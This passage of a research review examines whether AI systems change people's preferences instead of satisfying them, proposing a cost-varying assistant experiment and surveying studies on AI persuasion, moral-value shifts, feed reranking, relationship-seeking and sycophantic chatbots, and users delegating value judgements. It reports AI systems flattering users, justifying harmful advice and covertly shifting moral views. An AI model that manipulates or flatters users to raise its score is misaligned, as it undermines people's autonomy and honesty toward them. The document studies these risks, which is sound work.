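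Simulated users may be good enough to show that a training method rewards flattery, but they are a much poorer guide to how a particular person's wishes would change under pressure. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants. It ranked the four models in the same order as people had overall, but when it held the conversations itself, it picked the same favourite as the actual person only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. People's own ratings agreed with their rankings 69 per cent of the time.

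Real feedback is also noisier. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on feedback from real conversations improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. This noise could make a system slower to discover both good and bad strategies.

### An experiment that could tell

To show that a system changes preferences because this is cheaper than changing the world, an experiment has to make both possible and vary what they cost. Suppose an assistant serves a woman who wants an apple every day for ten days. It earns 1 point for each day she has the fruit she wants. Fetching an apple costs it *c* points, bananas are free, and a lesson that makes her prefer bananas costs 5 points once. Its totals are

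- fetching apples: 10 − 10*c*
- teaching her to want bananas: 10 − 5 = 5

so teaching pays when *c* is above 0.5. Researchers could train one group of assistants with *c* at 0.2 and another with *c* at 0.8. If the first group fetched apples and the second taught, that would be good evidence that the assistants were responding to the relative cost.

The experiment would need a control, because an assistant might change the user's taste by accident. A third group of assistants could train with *c* at 0.8 but with every day scored by her original wish for an apple. Teaching her to like bananas would then take 5 points off an assistant's score and add none. If these assistants still did so, the teaching would be a side effect.

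The researchers would also have to follow the same users throughout and measure what each one wanted without using her ratings of the assistant. They could offer her both fruits a few weeks later, with the assistant absent and the labels accurate. If she took the apple, the assistant had probably charmed or misled her without changing what she wanted.

The 2022 recommender simulation comes closest to this. Its main comparisons varied how far ahead the system looked and whether it gained by changing users' preferences, and the system's behaviour changed accordingly. They didn't vary how hard it was to satisfy the preferences users already had. In the booking experiment, satisfying users' existing preferences was impossible.

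A chatbot's written reasoning would be a poor substitute for such a test. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its behaviour. The researchers didn't involve real users because repeated deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical. A test that gave people a taste for bananas would be easier to defend than one that encouraged them to gamble, but participants would still have to consent first.

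## How far AI systems change what people want

In the cold-room example, the assistant relied mostly on persuasion because it took a tenth as much effort as heating, but that figure was invented. Experiments on people give some idea of how much effort persuasion really takes, although most of them measure something other than a preference.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot has given a woman a taste for bananas. They could ask her whether bananas are good for the heart, which would measure her belief. They could ask her to rate bananas from 0 to 100, which would measure her attitude, or overall judgement for or against them. Or they could offer her a banana and an apple and record her choice. If the chatbot had falsely told her that bananas prevent heart attacks, her answer, rating and choice might all change even if she still wanted the same things as before, to stay well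 and eat something nice. If she still chose the banana weeks later, after hearing the truth, that would be better evidence of a new preference.

### Fourteen minutes of argument

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold text conversations, most of them with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. The first three of their four experiments used British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Those who talked to an AI persuader moved about 13 points towards its position, compared with a control group who chatted to an AI about something non-political. Members of the public moved participants by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters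 had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours researching them.

In the fourth experiment, people had a conversation of about ten minutes and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. They asked about the same policies, typically ten months after the conversation. They also gave people from the donation experiment a new £1 to divide, typically four and a half months after their conversation.

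| | Straight after the conversation | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement, after talking to an AI** | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| **Agreement, after talking to a person** | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |
| **Donation, after talking to an AI** | 21.3 pence | No detectable effect |
| **Donation, after talking to a canvasser** | 6.6 pence | No detectable effect |

The AI's effect on agreement was still measurable, but it had shrunk by about 85 per cent. More of the effect seems to last over a shorter period. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

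These experiments measured attitudes and one small choice, and the AI seems to have changed them mainly by changing beliefs. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A woman who wants shorter hospital queues may come to support a policy after reading 37 claims about it, then lose interest as she forgets them, while still wanting shorter queues the whole time. The donations may have a similar explanation. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a gift would achieve, so people who already wanted to help children may simply have come to think that a few pence would do so.

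### Advice without a goal

An AI that only gives advice may have much less effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. On average, they chose to give £25.80 after discussing the decision with ChatGPT, £28.30 after discussing it with another participant, and £30.40 if they discussed it with nobody. The study had 572 people, including the human advisers, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

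Participants found ChatGPT's advice more convincing than a person's, yet it didn't affect their decisions, perhaps because ChatGPT had adapted to them. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Most participants would probably want the advice to adapt to them in this way. But ChatGPT had instructions only to discuss the donation, and the experiment didn't reward it for a larger gift.

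### Moral judgements

Moral views seem closer than policy opinions to what a person fundamentally cares about. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to change their ratings without telling them it was doing so. On a 9-point scale, the average rating of acts the chatbot defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. The average for acts it condemned rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later.

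The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way whenever people repeat them. Ratings in the comparison condition stayed steady, but they averaged about 5.5 at the start, so they had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues say that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer, which one might expect to follow a real change in values, didn't change consistently.

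Two other experiments measured more general tendencies. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who talked to a model programmed to reason from moral rules became more inclined to reason that way themselves. The effect partly wore off, but the tendency stayed above its starting level. A similar shift towards judging acts by their consequences showed no significant decline. Each group had only about 60 people. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that reflective conversations with an AI made people more intellectually humble, which roughly means more ready to accept that they might be wrong. The effect, 0.41 standard deviations in a study of 400 people, was the same 14 days later. An AI can therefore affect how people make moral judgments and how firmly they hold their beliefs, at least for a couple of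 weeks, though neither is quite the same as what they want.

### Reordering the feed

A social-media feed can influence people just by selecting what they see. Russell worried that selecting content for click-through would push users towards extremes. Researchers have tested the effect of selection by changing real users' feeds.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that tested five new ways of ranking posts on 9,386 users. Four of them were meant to reduce political polarization. The researchers named ten outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly: polarization, positive experiences on the platform and time spent there. Support for partisan violence, empathy between political groups, mental health and political knowledge did not change significantly.

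Another experiment used a browser extension to reorder posts without the platform's help. According to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), moving hostile partisan and anti-democratic posts up the feed increased affective polarization (roughly, dislike of political opponents), and moving them down reduced it. But the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that showing Facebook and Instagram users less from politically like-minded sources did not make their attitudes less polarized or extreme. These results may not conflict, because the Facebook and Instagram experiments changed which side the posts came from, whereas the browser extension changed how prominent hostile posts were, and hostility may matter more.

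These outcomes are mostly attitudes, apart from time on the platform, which reflects people's choices. Someone can dislike her opponents less and still want the same policies. The results also don't show whether the change would last once the feed went back to normal. *Opinion dynamics* points out that changing feeds also changes how people interact, so the results could understate what a platform can do. An experiment that changes one user's feed mostly doesn't change her friends' feeds or what they post in response.

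### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Trials of companions and assistants come closer to measuring preferences, because they can test whether using a system makes people want it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured wanting a chatbot separately from liking it and benefiting from it. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions behaved as if they were seeking a relationship, for instance by expressing emotion and interest in the user, while others were cold and formal.

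People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at ending the conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with these versions. People who had used them were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used the cold versions, but their emotional and social health was no better. In a separate group who had a single conversation, the relationship-seeking versions made no difference to interest in future AI companionship a month later, so the effect apparently requires repeated use.

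About 23 per cent of the daily users came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Under a fit objective, this would count as a success, since these people want a chatbot and have one. The result is probably the best evidence here of an AI changing a preference, but it is based on intentions people reported at the end of the trial, and it is unclear whether the wish lasted.

People may also want an AI more because they have learned what it can do. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 1,951 people chose whether to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI. In two of the three experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a human. In a 28-day study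 with 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. Random assignment shows that the AI caused the change in the short experiments. But someone who expected a useless reply and got a decent one has a good reason to choose differently, and under Russell's distinction that would be a preference update rather than a preference change.

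That explanation fits less well when flattery is what makes the AI more appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a three-week trial with 1,364 people. People generally preferred to take advice from friends and family, but the sycophantic AI reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. Feeling understood seemed to account for much of the reduction, while greater certainty did not.

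Any pleasant daily activity might have a similar effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted to an AI companion or played word games each day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chats.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations at first and by 0.16 two weeks after the break ended. They also said they were using AI less after the break. But usage records shared by some participants showed no significant difference between the groups, so trials that measure what people want only by asking them should be treated with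 caution.

The evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. The study didn't assign people to use the service, so unhappy people may have been the ones who kept using it. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and 108 of those, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether.

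### Asking an AI what is right

An assistant can also shape what people value because they ask it to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to analyse 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Among other things, the study looked for users who left value judgements to Claude. These users asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves had done wrong, and usually accepted the answer. Severe cases, in which someone routinely left moral judgement to the AI, made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

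The problem was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In about 8 per cent of these, the researchers saw a moderate or severe potential for the AI to distort what the user believed, valued or did.

Sharma and colleagues write of "potential" because they saw each conversation in isolation and rarely knew what the user had valued before it. A woman who asks whether she should leave her husband, and is told yes, may have adopted the AI's values, or she may equally have decided a month earlier and wanted support. They found no case in that week's data where a user's value judgement had clearly been distorted, but their method could detect one only if the user said so in the same conversation. The study therefore measures how often people delegate these judgements, but doesn't estimate how often their values change.

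### Whether people are glad of the change

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, and most of those users kept believing them. People who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives were often less happy, and some wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me".

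A thumbs-up shows that the user liked the conversation at the time. Even sincere, lasting approval proves little if the AI produced it, as it did with the soothed Alice. Regret is more informative, since it suggests that the person kept her earlier values and now judges what she did by them. But many of the regretted messages led to quarrels or rejection, and people also regret acting on their own ideas when the results are bad.

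People's own sense of whether they are being influenced is also unreliable. In the study by Teng and colleagues, participants found the chatbot that was secretly set up to change their moral views as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. In the donation study by Maier and colleagues, the more an adviser agreed with participants, the less manipulative they thought the adviser was.

Researchers could learn more by asking people whose preferences a chatbot has not yet shaped. They could tell a control group that after a month with a friendly chatbot, people tend to want AI companionship more, enjoy the chatbot less and feel no better, and then ask whether they would like that to happen to them. Like any request for approval in advance, this might count against changes such as Daniel's love of jazz, but it seems a fair test of a change that brings no measurable benefit.

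### Where changing the person looks cheap

The persuasion experiments measured how much people changed but didn't measure the cost of giving them what they already wanted, so they provide only half of the comparison. Still, they suggest that persuasion is cheap when an AI needs someone to make only one decision, soon after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in wages and raised the average gift by less than 7 pence. The AI raised it by three times as much, presumably at a tiny fraction of the cost. If an assistant is scored on what a user wants at the end of a conversation, its score is the same even if the effect later disappears.

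If a preference has to last, persuasion takes more effort when its effect fades. The assistant that taught the woman to like bananas needed 18 weeks to recover the cost of the lessons, so if her new taste had worn off sooner, it would have done better to keep buying apples. When people talked to GPT-4o about politics, the effect on their opinions shrank by more than half in about four weeks. A taste for fruit may last longer than an opinion about policy, and an assistant that talks to someone every day could keep renewing the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

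Compared with changing the world, changing the person looks easiest when the person wants company. Helping a lonely man find friends is slow and may fail, while a chatbot is available at any hour. If he comes to want the chatbot instead, the AI can satisfy that want very easily. The shift that Kirk and colleagues measured was modest, but they did not try to make it as large as possible. Zhao and colleagues' participants, who mostly used AI for work, saw more people when they gave it up, so the chatbot may also reduce the human company he first wanted.

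Reordering a feed also takes little effort, and a platform can do it for every user at once, so even a small average effect could be useful to the platform. But the feed experiments showed changes in how people feel about their opponents, and did not show that users became easier to predict or please, which is what would raise the platform's score.

None of these studies tried to change a preference that someone had built a life around, such as wanting children or belonging to a religion. They also didn't test whether an AI can first remove a person's objection to being changed, as Zinke suggested for Ann. Preferences that central to a person's life may be very hard to change, but the small effects on policy opinions and donations after several months aren't evidence of that, because each person had only one or a few short conversations. A longer, more determined attempt would tell us more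 but would be hard to justify.
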